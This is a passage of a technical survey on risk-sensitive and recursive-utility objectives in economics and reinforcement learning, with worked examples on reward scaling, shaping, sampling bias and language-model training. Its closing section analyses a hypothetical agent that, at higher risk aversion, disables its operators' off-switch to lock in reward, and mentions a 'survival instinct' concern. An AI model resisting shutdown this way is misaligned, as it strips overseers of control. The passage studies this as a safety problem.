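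Kubler and colleagues show that this problem can disappear in a particular market. They consider an agent with constant λ and ψ that divides its wealth between consumption and risky assets in each period. Its choices are time consistent exactly when the certainty equivalent of the return on its best portfolio is the same in every state that can occur at a given date. Independent and identically distributed returns satisfy this condition. The agent then saves the same share of its wealth in every state and has no reason to revise its plan when news arrives. Selden-Stux and Epstein-Zin utility still rank early tosses differently, but such a market offers no early tosses. The two utilities coincide over the consumption plans it does offer, so they lead to identical demands for assets.

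An economist who assumes independent growth can therefore keep the asset prices of the Epstein-Zin model without its timing premium. This does not work for the long-run risk model, because its shocks to growth persist and the condition on returns will generally fail. Kubler and colleagues estimate the welfare loss from inconsistency in such cases, using a calibrated two-state process for asset prices. At λ = 10, the loss is small for ψ up to 0.5, about 1 per cent for ψ between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4 per cent at ψ = 1.5. They warn that these losses are not directly comparable with the 30 per cent premium, which comes from a very different process.

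### Plans that are better whatever happens

Requiring monotonicity also narrows the choice. If one plan's stream is at least as good as another's however the chance events turn out, the agent must judge the first plan at least as good. Epstein-Zin utility can violate this. An example again uses an agent with γ = 0.9, ψ = 2 and λ = 2, and two plans whose consumption at the next step depends on a fair coin.

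| Plan | Now | Heads | Tails | √V of the heads stream | √V of the tails stream | √V before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.21 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.28 |

The agent prefers A's stream to B's whether the coin lands heads or tails, but before the toss it prefers plan B. The gamble in A is worth 1.8 and the gamble in B 6.4, so the totals are 2 + 0.9√1.8 ≈ 3.21 for A and 1 + 0.9√6.4 ≈ 3.28 for B. Plan B saves more today, which makes tomorrow's risk proportionally smaller. Its better result is four times the worse one, compared with nine times in A. For this agent, the smaller risk outweighs the lower value of B's stream under either result of the toss.

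Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, derived formulas for all preferences over temporal lotteries that are both recursive and monotone. Uzawa-Epstein and risk-sensitive preferences belong to this class, but several of the models that Epstein, Zin and Weil suggested do not. The first two are easy to check. Under the risk-sensitive recursion, a plan that gives up d today and adds less than d/γ to tomorrow's value in every possible result is worse in all of them. It is also worse before the toss, because adding a constant to a gamble adds the same constant to its entropic certainty equivalent, which therefore rises by less than d/γ. Under the Uzawa-Epstein recursion, the value before the toss is the average of the values after it.

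A defender of Epstein-Zin utility could reply that living with the risk today is part of the agent's experience, so plan A does not deliver quite the same thing as the known stream after heads. This is consistent with caring about timing, but it makes advice awkward, because someone who had secretly seen the coin would recommend A whichever way it landed, and the agent would still want B.

Monotonicity also has a drawback, because the entropic certainty equivalent does not scale with the rewards. At λ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth 0.57, but an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth only 0.69, and no larger prize raises that figure noticeably. A λ that gives sensible caution about small rewards makes the agent attend almost only to the worst case when rewards are large. Epstein-Zin utility does scale with the rewards, which matters to economists who study consumption that grows over centuries.

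### Nested risk measures

Acciaio and Penner interpret a convex risk measure as the least capital that makes a financial position acceptable, and they define it by a few conditions. Larger payoffs carry less risk, a sure payment reduces the required capital by exactly its amount, and the risk of a mixture of two positions is never greater than the corresponding average of their risks. With its sign reversed, such a measure can serve as the certainty equivalent in the recursion. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. At each step, the agent applies the measure to the value of the next step, which was itself computed by applying the measure to the step after it.

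*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) motivates the method with a choice between two bills. The first is $1,000 today. The second requires $1,000 on each of twenty days with a probability of 4.75 per cent, and otherwise nothing. The second bill has a mean of $950, but a cautious person might prefer the first because the second could cost $20,000. No discounted sum of expected period utilities allows this preference, because it ignores the correlation between days. Without discounting, nested CVaR allows it for any α below 0.95. At α = ½, it values the second bill at $1,900.

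Nested CVaR differs from the CVaR of the total. In another of Osogami's examples, a journey takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has a probability of 0.9. In busy traffic it takes anywhere from 20 to 80 minutes, all equally likely. The worst half of all cases contains every busy journey, averaging 50 minutes, and some normal ones, so the CVaR of the total is (0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 18 minutes. Nested CVaR applies the measure twice, first after the driver learns the traffic conditions and then across those conditions. The worst half of busy journeys averages 65 minutes, and normal journeys still take 10. Applying the measure again to these two values gives a nested CVaR of (0.1 × 65 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 21 minutes.

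As a result, an agent that uses nested CVaR can value its prospects less merely because it learns the outcome in two stages instead of one. The timing of a single toss has no such effect, because scaling a gamble by γ scales its CVaR by the same factor.

Nesting also changes which plan counts as best. In the earlier example of a coin toss followed by a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 2 or 10, the agent at α = ¾ planned to take the 4 and then switched to the gamble. Under nested CVaR, it plans to gamble from the start and keeps to the plan, because gambling has a nested value of 1.56, compared with 1.33 for taking the 4. But the CVaR of the total return is only 0.67 for gambling, compared with 1.33 for taking the 4, so the agent is no longer maximizing the CVaR of its total return.

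Nested CVaR's caution builds up over long horizons. Suppose a hundred fair coins are tossed one after another, and each pays 0 or 1. The average of the worst half of all totals is about 46, close to the mean of 50, because good and bad luck largely cancel. Nested CVaR at α = ½ replaces each coin by the average of its worst half, which is 0, so it values the whole sequence at 0. It can weight a run of k bad draws by up to 1/αᵏ times its probability, which is about a million times for twenty draws at α = ½. A designer can raise α towards 1 for long problems, but α then no longer describes a fraction of cases that anyone cares about.

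Nesting does not change the entropic certainty equivalent of an undiscounted total. At λ = 1, each of the hundred coins is worth 0.38 and the sequence is worth 38, whether the agent applies the formula once to the total or at every step. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under mild conditions, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the total, only the entropic one has this property, with the mean as a limiting case. If nesting makes no difference, we can replace any part of a lottery with its certainty equivalent without changing the value of the whole. This gives expected-utility independence, and the rest follows as in the theorem of Marthe and colleagues.

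| Objective, with γ < 1 and aversion to risk | Same rule at every date, without broken plans | Timing indifference | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted sum of a concave u | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility of the return | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-sensitive recursion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nested CVaR | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epstein-Zin, λ different from 1/ψ | Yes | No | Only in special cases, such as ψ = 1 |
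| Selden-Stux, λ different from 1/ψ | No | Yes | Not in general |

### When the recursion has one solution

Over an infinite horizon, a recursion defines the agent's objective unambiguously only if exactly one value function satisfies it. With bounded rewards, V = r + γCE(V′) has exactly one bounded solution if CE increases with V′ and adding a constant to V′ adds the same constant to CE(V′). Under these conditions, the certainty equivalents of two candidate value functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the candidates, so each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary dynamic programming. The risk-sensitive recursion and nested CVaR both meet these conditions.

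Epstein-Zin utility does not pass on constants unchanged, so this argument fails. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, note that models with recursive preferences often lack the shrinking property that traditional methods depend on. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak multiply values by a constant instead of adding one. If we multiply all future values by some k between 0 and 1, today's outcome does not shrink with them, so the updated value falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose that v and w both solve the recursion, and let k be the largest number for which w is at least kv in every state. If k were below 1, updating both sides would show that w is at least k′v for some k′ greater than k, which contradicts the choice of k. So w is at least v, and by the same reasoning v is at least w, which means they are equal.

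The proof covers Epstein-Zin utility for all positive λ and ψ other than 1, whereas earlier results covered only some combinations. It also covers a hybrid that puts the entropic certainty equivalent into the Epstein-Zin aggregator. Under mild continuity conditions, at least one optimal policy uses the same rule at every date. The main restriction is that each period's outcome must lie between two fixed positive numbers, which excludes the zero and negative rewards common in reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward would satisfy the restriction but also change an Epstein-Zin agent's attitude to risk.

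In economics, the upper bound is often the harder restriction, because consumption may grow without limit. Montrucchio and Stanca replace it with a condition on growth. Let m be the certainty equivalent of the factor by which consumption grows in the next period, given the current state. Their condition for a solution amounts to

γm^(1−1/ψ) < 1

in every state, by some fixed margin. For sure growth, this is the condition that Bleichrodt and colleagues derived from tail robustness, with 1 − 1/ψ as the power of consumption. If ψ is above 1, consumption must not grow too fast. If ψ is below 1, it must not grow too slowly, because the exponent is negative and the power of consumption explodes as consumption shrinks. When the left-hand side is at least 1 in every state, no solution exists.

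They check the condition in a model in which yearly consumption either grows by 5.4 per cent or falls by 1.6 per cent, with γ = 0.95. A solution exists for every λ up to 10 and every ψ from 0.1 upwards, excluding λ = 1 and ψ = 1. The margin is not large at the extremes. With λ = 10, there is no solution for ψ above about 9.7 if both growth factors are raised by 5 per cent, or for ψ between 0.1 and about 0.2 if they are lowered by 3 per cent.

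Even when a solution exists, there can be others that grow or shrink out of all proportion to consumption. Suppose consumption is always 1 and there is no risk. With ψ = 2 and the factor 1 − γ restored, the recursion is

√Vₜ = (1 − γ) + γ√Vₜ₊₁.

The sensible solution is V = 1 at every date, but √Vₜ = 1 + Aγ⁻ᵗ also works for any positive A. Each date's value is high only because the next date's value is higher. The ordinary discounted sum has the same spurious solutions, but when rewards are bounded we can normally exclude them without comment. When consumption is unbounded, Montrucchio and Stanca require the value to stay between two fixed positive multiples of consumption. For a risk-averse Epstein-Zin agent with ψ below 1, the growth condition then ensures exactly one solution. With ψ above 1, the result also requires m to stay above some positive number.

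When ψ = 1, this requirement sometimes excludes every solution. One might instead look for a value equal to consumption times a function of the current state. When ψ differs from 1, at most one such value stays within fixed multiples of consumption. But in a version of the Bansal-Yaron model with constant volatility and ψ = 1, Montrucchio and Stanca find two values of this form, so the recursion alone does not determine how the agent ranks its plans.

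## What changes when agents are trained on these objectives

The axioms take the rewards as given, but engineers who train agents often rescale rewards, add bonuses to them and estimate values from samples. These steps mostly leave the best policy unchanged under the expected discounted sum, but they can change it under a risk-sensitive objective.

### Changing the unit and the zero of reward

The table shows whether the best policy stays the same when the designer changes every reward in the same way. Its entries apply to tasks that never end, with γ below 1 and a positive multiplier.

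| Objective | Multiply every reward by a constant | Add a constant to every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted sum | Same policy | Same policy |
| Exponential utility | May change | Same policy |
| CVaR | Same policy | Same policy |
| Epstein-Zin utility | Same policy | May change |

Adding c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ). The mean and CVaR rise by the same amount, and exponential utility is multiplied by a fixed factor. CVaR behaves predictably when returns are shifted or scaled because it is a coherent risk measure. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) lists the four defining conditions, which include translation invariance (adding a sure amount shifts the measure by that amount) and positive homogeneity (doubling every outcome doubles the risk).

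In a task that can end, adding a positive constant to each reward also favors longer episodes, so it can change the best choice even when the agent maximizes the expected sum. Without discounting, for example, finishing now for 5 is better than earning 1 and then 3. If the designer adds 2 to each reward, finishing now earns 7 and continuing earns 8.

Under exponential utility, multiplying all rewards by k has the same effect as multiplying λ by k, which can change the agent's choices. In an example from Thoppe and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0.9 can play safe, which earns 0 and leaves its state unchanged, or take a risk, which earns 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of trapping it in a state with a reward of −10 per step forever, worth −100 in total after discounting. A risk-neutral agent takes the risk, which is worth about 0.92, compared with 0.83 for playing safe once and then taking it.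 Under the risk-sensitive recursion with λ = 0.1, the risk is worth −47.59, so the agent plays safe.

Suppose an engineer now divides all rewards by 50 and leaves λ at 0.1. This is equivalent to setting λ to 0.002 in the original units, and below about 0.0021 the agent takes the risk. It now accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster at every step, although the task and the stated risk aversion haven't changed.

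Epstein-Zin utility has the opposite weakness, in that adding a constant to every amount can change the agent's preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent with λ = 2 consumes 1 or 4 in every later period. The gamble is worth 1.6 to the agent, so it prefers a sure 1.7 forever. If we multiply every amount by ten, the gamble is worth 16 and the agent still prefers the sure amount, now 17. If we instead add 5 to every original amount, the gamble between 6 and 9 is worth 7.2 and the sure amount is 6.7. The agent now prefers the gamble because the same risk is a smaller share of the total.

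Coache and Jaimungal (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* that critics of positive homogeneity proposed the broader class of convex measures because risk may grow nonlinearly with the size of a position. This is a good reason for an objective to depend on scale when rewards are sums of money. But in much of reinforcement learning the unit of reward is arbitrary, and training code often divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Under exponential utility, the agent's real risk aversion then changes with the estimate. Designers who want a particular level of caution have to fix λ and the reward scale together.

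### Bonuses that should not change the goal

Designers often add bonuses to rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, the designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₁),

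because each positive term cancels the next negative one. (The potential must be bounded, or zero at the end if the task ends.) In the three-step machine problem, let Φ be 5 for a sound machine and 0 otherwise. The rewards 10, 1, 10 become 5, 5.5, 5, and at γ = 0.9 the return falls from 19 to 14.

Potential-based shaping shifts every return from a given starting state by the same amount. A static risk objective ranks policies the same way after this shift if adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the objective, as it does for the mean, CVaR and the entropic certainty equivalent. Other utilities, such as the square root of the return, can rank policies differently after the shift. If the starting state is random, the potential should be the same at every possible start, because otherwise shaping can change which starts count among the worst cases for CVaR.

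Recursive risk objectives need more care because the bonus for reaching s′ is uncertain. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and no reward now. The prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.566 = 0.51. Suppose also that Φ equals the true value of each next state, which is the ideal potential for fast learning. After shaping, both next states are worth 0, and the difference between them has moved into the bonus. A program that averages the bonus into today's reward computes 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 (leaving out −Φ(s), which is the same for every action), so it loses the penalty for risk. To keep the penalty, the program has to add Φ(s′) to the value of s′ before taking the certainty equivalent.

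### Why one sampled next state is not enough

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state that occurred. This target is noisy, but its mean is correct, so the noise averages out.

A certainty equivalent doesn't work this way. With a single sample, the entropic formula gives

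−(1/λ) ln exp(−λV′) = V′,

so the risk attitude cancels and the agent learns to be risk-neutral. More samples help only gradually. For a coin toss between 0 and 2 with λ = 1, the correct value is 0.57. The average estimate is 1 from one sample, 0.78 from two and about 0.60 from ten.

Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, give the approximate size of the error. Let f be the utility, M its true mean, and M̂ the average of f over n samples. The bias of f⁻¹(M̂) is about

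½ (f⁻¹)″(M) × Var(M̂).

For the coin, this is 0.29/n. The bias grows with the curvature of the utility and the spread of future values, so it is largest where risk aversion has the most effect.

Estimates of the certainty equivalent from sampled next states are worst when disasters are rare. In the example from Thoppe and colleagues, the certainty equivalent of the state after the risky action is −54.0 at λ = 0.1, if the agent plays safe from then on. A sample of ten next states contains no disaster 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 0. The average estimate over all samples of ten is about −7.4. An engineer who used such estimates would believe that the agent was far more cautious than it was.

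### Averaging before taking the logarithm

The remedy is to average the utilities over many steps and apply the inverse f⁻¹ only afterwards. Thoppe and colleagues offer two versions for the risk-sensitive recursion. In one, the learner keeps a running average of the exponentials for each state and action and updates it quickly. It then moves Q slowly towards the value that the logarithm of this average implies. In the other, the learner stores x(s, a) = exp(−(λ/γ)Q(s, a)) instead of Q, which satisfies

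x(s, a) = exp(−(λ/γ)r) × E[(min x(s′, a′))^γ].

The expectation is now on the outside, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased target.

Both algorithms provably converge to the solution of the recursion. If the learner can draw states and actions independently, as from a simulator, the first algorithm's error is guaranteed to shrink almost as fast as 1/√n after n updates, so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as many samples. The proof of a similar rate for the second algorithm covers only a problem with a single unknown number. The only other evidence is the two-state example, whose values are solved exactly, so the results do not show how the algorithms behave on a large task.

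Storing exponentials is likely to cause overflow there. In the two-state example, the trap has x ≈ 67,000. At γ = 0.99, the same trap is worth −1,000 and x is about 7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Reducing λ or scaling down the rewards avoids the overflow but also makes the agent less risk-averse.

Peng and Guo use neural networks, which can handle more states than a table. One network represents the value of each state, one the policy, and one the certainty equivalent for each state and action. They train the last one by minimising the squared difference between f of its output and the average of f over sampled next values. Minimising squared error trains a network towards a conditional mean, so the network combines information from similar states before it applies f⁻¹. The separate network also makes it possible to compare actions that the policy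 would not normally take.

A variant splits the certainty equivalent into an ordinary mean and a gap due to risk. For a risk-averse agent the gap can't be negative, and the network can enforce this. To keep training stable, Peng and Guo compute targets from slowly changing copies of the networks and update the policy less often than the rest.

The tests covered control problems with exponential certainty equivalents, macroeconomic models with Epstein-Zin utility, and the division of wealth among several assets. The baselines were exact formulas where these exist and value iteration on a grid elsewhere. On newly simulated states, the errors in the Bellman equation and in the conditions for an optimal choice were between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most problems. An earlier deep-learning method (Friedl et al., 2023) computed each certainty equivalent on a grid of possible shocks. With five grid points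 per shock, three shocks require 125 points and ten require almost 10 million, so sampling has a clear advantage in models with many shocks.

A small Bellman error shows that the networks nearly satisfy the recursion. If the recursion has more than one solution, as Montrucchio and Stanca found in a model with ψ = 1, a small error does not identify the agent's preferences. The comparisons with exact formulas are therefore more convincing evidence.

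### Learning whole distributions

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) extends Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR to other static risk objectives. It replaces the distance to the target with its negative, called the stock and written c. A reward r changes the stock to (c + r)/γ. If G is the return still to come, then c + G at step t equals the sum of the initial stock and the whole return, divided by γᵗ. The agent learns the distribution of c + G for each action and picks the action whose distribution scores best. This works if dividing by γᵗ never changes which distribution scores better. Expected shortfall below zero meets this condition, so the method still covers CVaR, with an initial stock of minus the target. Exponential utility doesn't meet it when γ is below 1.

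Marthe and colleagues showed that learning distributions does not by itself enlarge the set of objectives that backward planning can optimise. Adding stock to the state does enlarge it, and Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that planning with distributions can then optimise some objectives that planning with single values can't.

The initial stock can also set the return an agent aims for. Suppose an agent's objective is to bring c + G as close to zero as possible, without discounting. With an initial stock of −3, it aims for a return of 3, and after a reward of 1 it aims for 2 more. Ávila Pires and colleagues built such an agent by adding stock to an existing deep-learning algorithm that estimates the quantiles of the return. They tested it in small grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach various requested scores within a range. An agent that maximises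 the expected score would need a new reward function for each requested score.

Policy-gradient methods avoid the augmented state by searching directly among a fixed family of policies, at the price of finding only a local optimum. For CVaR, Tamar and colleagues obtain a simple rule. Sample trajectories, find the threshold q that separates the worst fraction α, and change the policy in the direction

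E[(G − q) × ∇ ln P(trajectory), given that G < q].

The learner discards all but the worst fraction α of trajectories, so at α = 0.05 it learns from only fifty in a thousand. If failure is common and every failure earns the same return, even those fifty provide no signal, because G − q is zero for all of them. For example, an agent that earns 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and succeeds once in a hundred tries, learns nothing from its successes at any α below 0.99.

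### Epstein-Zin utility and a portfolio of funds

Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, to train agents to divide wealth among 110 exchange-traded funds listed in South Korea. The three objectives were the discounted sum of portfolio returns, the same sum with a variance penalty subtracted at each step, and Epstein-Zin utility with λ = 5. Chang estimated the certainty equivalent from ten sampled next states. The table gives averages over ten splits of the price history into training and test periods. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

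| Agent | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discounted sum | 1.22 | 12.3% | −6.5% |
| PPO, mean and variance | 1.43 | 13.7% | −3.7% |
| PPO, Epstein-Zin | 2.07 | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| Random choices (two sets of runs) | 2.28 and 2.66 | 6.7% | −0.1% and 1.7% |

Epstein-Zin utility did better than the other two objectives, but the random agents had higher Sharpe ratios and smaller drawdowns than any PPO agent. Dividing the money equally gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to 2.7. Chang acknowledges that the benefit is relative to weak baselines. Each split had only one training run, the results varied by about 1 from split to split, and the test periods probably overlap, since all ten splits use the same price history.

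A further test makes it doubtful that risk aversion caused the improvement. Chang varied the number of sampled next states for four lengths of training window. Averaged over the four lengths, the Sharpe ratio was 2.43 with one sample, 0.46 with ten and 1.42 with twenty. With one sample, the certainty equivalent is the sampled value, so λ had no effect on it in the setting with the best results. The gain may come from some other difference between the training targets. The listed settings also include ψ = 1, where the value formula divides by zero and needs a separate limit.

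### Replacing the sum

Instead of changing the attitude to risk, one can change how rewards combine over time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the reward function and replace the sum with another rule that can run backwards along a trajectory. The rule has an initial value, an update that combines each reward with the result for everything after it, and sometimes a final calculation. For the discounted minimum, the initial value is infinity and the update is

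m = min(r, γm′).

The careful machine operator's rewards are 10, 1, 10, and γ = 0.9. Working backwards, the result is 10 at step 3, min(1, 9) = 1 at step 2, and min(10, 0.9) = 0.9 at step 1. Computing the mean instead requires two running numbers, a count and a total, and a division at the end. The table compares the two policies for a machine that is worn at step 2.

| Rule | Careful: 10, 1, 10 | Careless: 10, 4, 4 |
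|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 19.00 | 16.84 |
| Discounted maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted minimum | 0.9 | 3.24 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 |
| Variance of the rewards | 18 | 8 |

The sum and the mean favour the careful policy, the minimum and a low variance favour the careless one, and the maximum is the same for both. The variance measures how much the rewards change along one trajectory. Both reward streams are certain once the machine has worn, so penalising this variance discourages uneven rewards rather than risk.

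When rewards are positive and bounded, discounting also pulls the minimum toward zero as the task gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 4 at every step becomes 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on. In an endless task, every policy therefore scores zero. Costs don't cause this problem, because discounting makes later costs less severe.

Planning backwards can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent wants the highest mean reward and can either finish with a single 5 or collect 4 twice. If it considers only future rewards, it prefers the 5. But if it has already received a 0, taking the 5 gives a mean of 2.5 and collecting the 4s gives 2.67, so it should collect the 4s. When the objective is the maximum reward, chance causes a different error, because the expected maximum is not the maximum of the expectations. With a reward of 1 now, an even chance of 0 or 2 next, and no discounting,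 the expected maximum is 1.5, but max(1, E[V′]) is 1. Tang and colleagues can represent the expected maximum by tracking distributions, but they leave a full study of learning in such cases to later work.

Agents trained with standard learning algorithms behaved differently depending on how their rewards were combined. In a small grid world, an agent trained on its largest single reward ignored the penalties along the way and took a short path to the goal. In a simulated lunar lander, training on the sum of rewards produced balanced landings, training on the maximum produced aggressive thrust and a risk of crashing, and training on the minimum produced a cautious descent. With the sum minus the variance, the lander hovered until the attempt ended, because the large reward for landing or the large penalty for crashing would have increased the variance.

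They also trained agents to maximise the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio directly. Over five runs, the average ratio in the test period was 1.12, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.2. The lead over the better earlier method is only about 1.2 standard errors, so five runs are too few to establish that the new method is better.

### Language models

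A language model trained by reinforcement learning usually receives one score for a finished response, for example from a program that checks the answer. With γ = 1 and no earlier rewards, this score is the return, so the conflict between discounting and exponential utility does not arise.

If the scoring is deterministic, the only randomness for a given prompt comes from the model's sampling of words. The mean, exponential utility and CVaR then have the same best policy, which is always to give the response with the highest score. Risk attitude matters when the model can't learn that policy, when the scores are noisy, or when one set of parameters has to handle many prompts.

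Suppose each response scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that a response to a given prompt is right. Best-of-k training maximises the expected highest score among k sampled responses, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows how much each objective gains from a small increase in p, relative to the gain in the mean score, for a hard prompt and an easy one.

| Objective, applied to each prompt | Hard prompt, p = 0.01 | Easy prompt, p = 0.9 |
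|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 8 | 7.5 | Almost 0 |
| Risk-seeking exponential, λ = −3 | 5.3 | 0.35 |
| Risk-averse exponential, λ = 3 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 2 |

Best-of-k and risk-seeking objectives focus training on problems the model rarely solves, while risk-averse objectives focus it on making frequent successes reliable. Thoppe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yuhua Jiang and colleagues that uses exponential objectives to train language models and, according to its title, aims to alleviate "exploration dilemmas". A risk-seeking objective suits that aim because it gives rare successes more influence on what the model learns.

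The differences in the table depend on computing a certainty equivalent for each prompt and then averaging. If the designer instead averages the exponential utility of scores across all prompts, a prompt scored 0 or 1 contributes 1 + p(e^(−λ) − 1) on average, which is linear in p. Every prompt then has the same weight, as under the mean, so the risk attitude has no effect.

With graded scores, the objectives can also favor different answers to a single prompt. Suppose a plain style of answer always scores 0.6, and a bold style scores 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. A user who sees one response does better on average with the plain style, 0.6 against 0.4. The best of four responses averages 0.6 for the plain style and 0.87 for the bold one. But if nine responses in ten score 0 for an unrelated reason, such as a formatting error, the best of four averages 0.21 for the plain style and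 0.15 for the bold one. Mixing both options with the same third lottery reverses the preference, so best-of-k violates expected-utility independence, as CVaR does.

Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference, the highest achievable value of the mean score minus the penalty is

b ln E[exp(score/b)],

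where E averages over the reference model's responses. This is the entropic certainty equivalent with λ = −1/b, a risk-seeking one. Suppose the reference model succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts and b = 0.2. The best trained model succeeds on 94 per cent, pays a penalty of 0.39 and has a value of 0.55. The formula is that of the imaginary opponent in the earlier sections with the sign reversed, since the trainer changes the probabilities to raise the score instead of lowering it. It does not make the trained model fond of gambling. If the scorer is noisy, the objective still uses the mean score of each response.

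### Would risk-averse agents be safer?

The usual argument for risk-sensitive objectives is that an agent can do well on average and still cause rare disasters. Coache and Jaimungal give the example of a self-driving car, which should allow for weather and road conditions as well as perform well on average. They also argue that risk-averse strategies are more robust. The mathematics supports this to some extent. A coherent risk measure is the worst expected result over a set of probability distributions, so an agent that does well on it also does well in expectation under every distribution in the set.

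This protection does not extend to events to which the agent assigns zero probability, because no finite λ gives them any weight. A learner can easily make that estimate for an event that is possible. An agent that takes a 1 per cent risk of disaster a hundred times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the disaster, and until it does, its estimates do not include it. The protection also does not cover harm that the reward function leaves out, however often the agent causes it.

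Risk aversion might also restrain an agent that could gain a lot by breaking its rules. Suppose obeying earns a sure 10, while breaking the rules earns 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximises the mean breaks the rules, since doing so earns 50 on average. An agent with exponential utility and λ = 0.1 values the attempt at only 0.51, so it obeys. The argument assumes that obeying is the safe option.

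In other situations, the option with a guaranteed reward may be the one the designer wants to prevent. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if its operators switch it off, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they will. The agent can disable the switch, which reduces its reward by 2 but guarantees it 8.

| λ | Value of breaking the rules (obeying is worth 10) | Value of leaving the switch alone (disabling it is worth 8) |
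|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 8.41 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

The risk-neutral agent breaks the rules but leaves the switch alone. At λ = 0.1, the agent obeys the rules and leaves the switch alone. At λ = 1, it obeys the rules but disables the switch, because the operators have become its main source of risk. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as raising λ from 0.1 to 1, so a change of units could cause the λ = 0.1 agent to disable the switch.

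Chang recommends recursive utility partly because having to trade off consuming now against preserving value for later can act as a "survival instinct" that makes an agent more careful. That may be useful in a portfolio manager, but a strong interest in its own future value is concerning in an agent that operators sometimes need to stop. The lunar lander that hovered until its attempt ended shows a milder version of the problem, since the variance penalty made hovering look safer than trying to land.

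The designer can change which option is safe. If the agent also receives a reward of 10 when its operators switch it off, leaving the switch alone guarantees 10, and the agent leaves it alone at every λ. But to set that reward correctly, the designer has to know how much reward the agent would have received if it had kept running.
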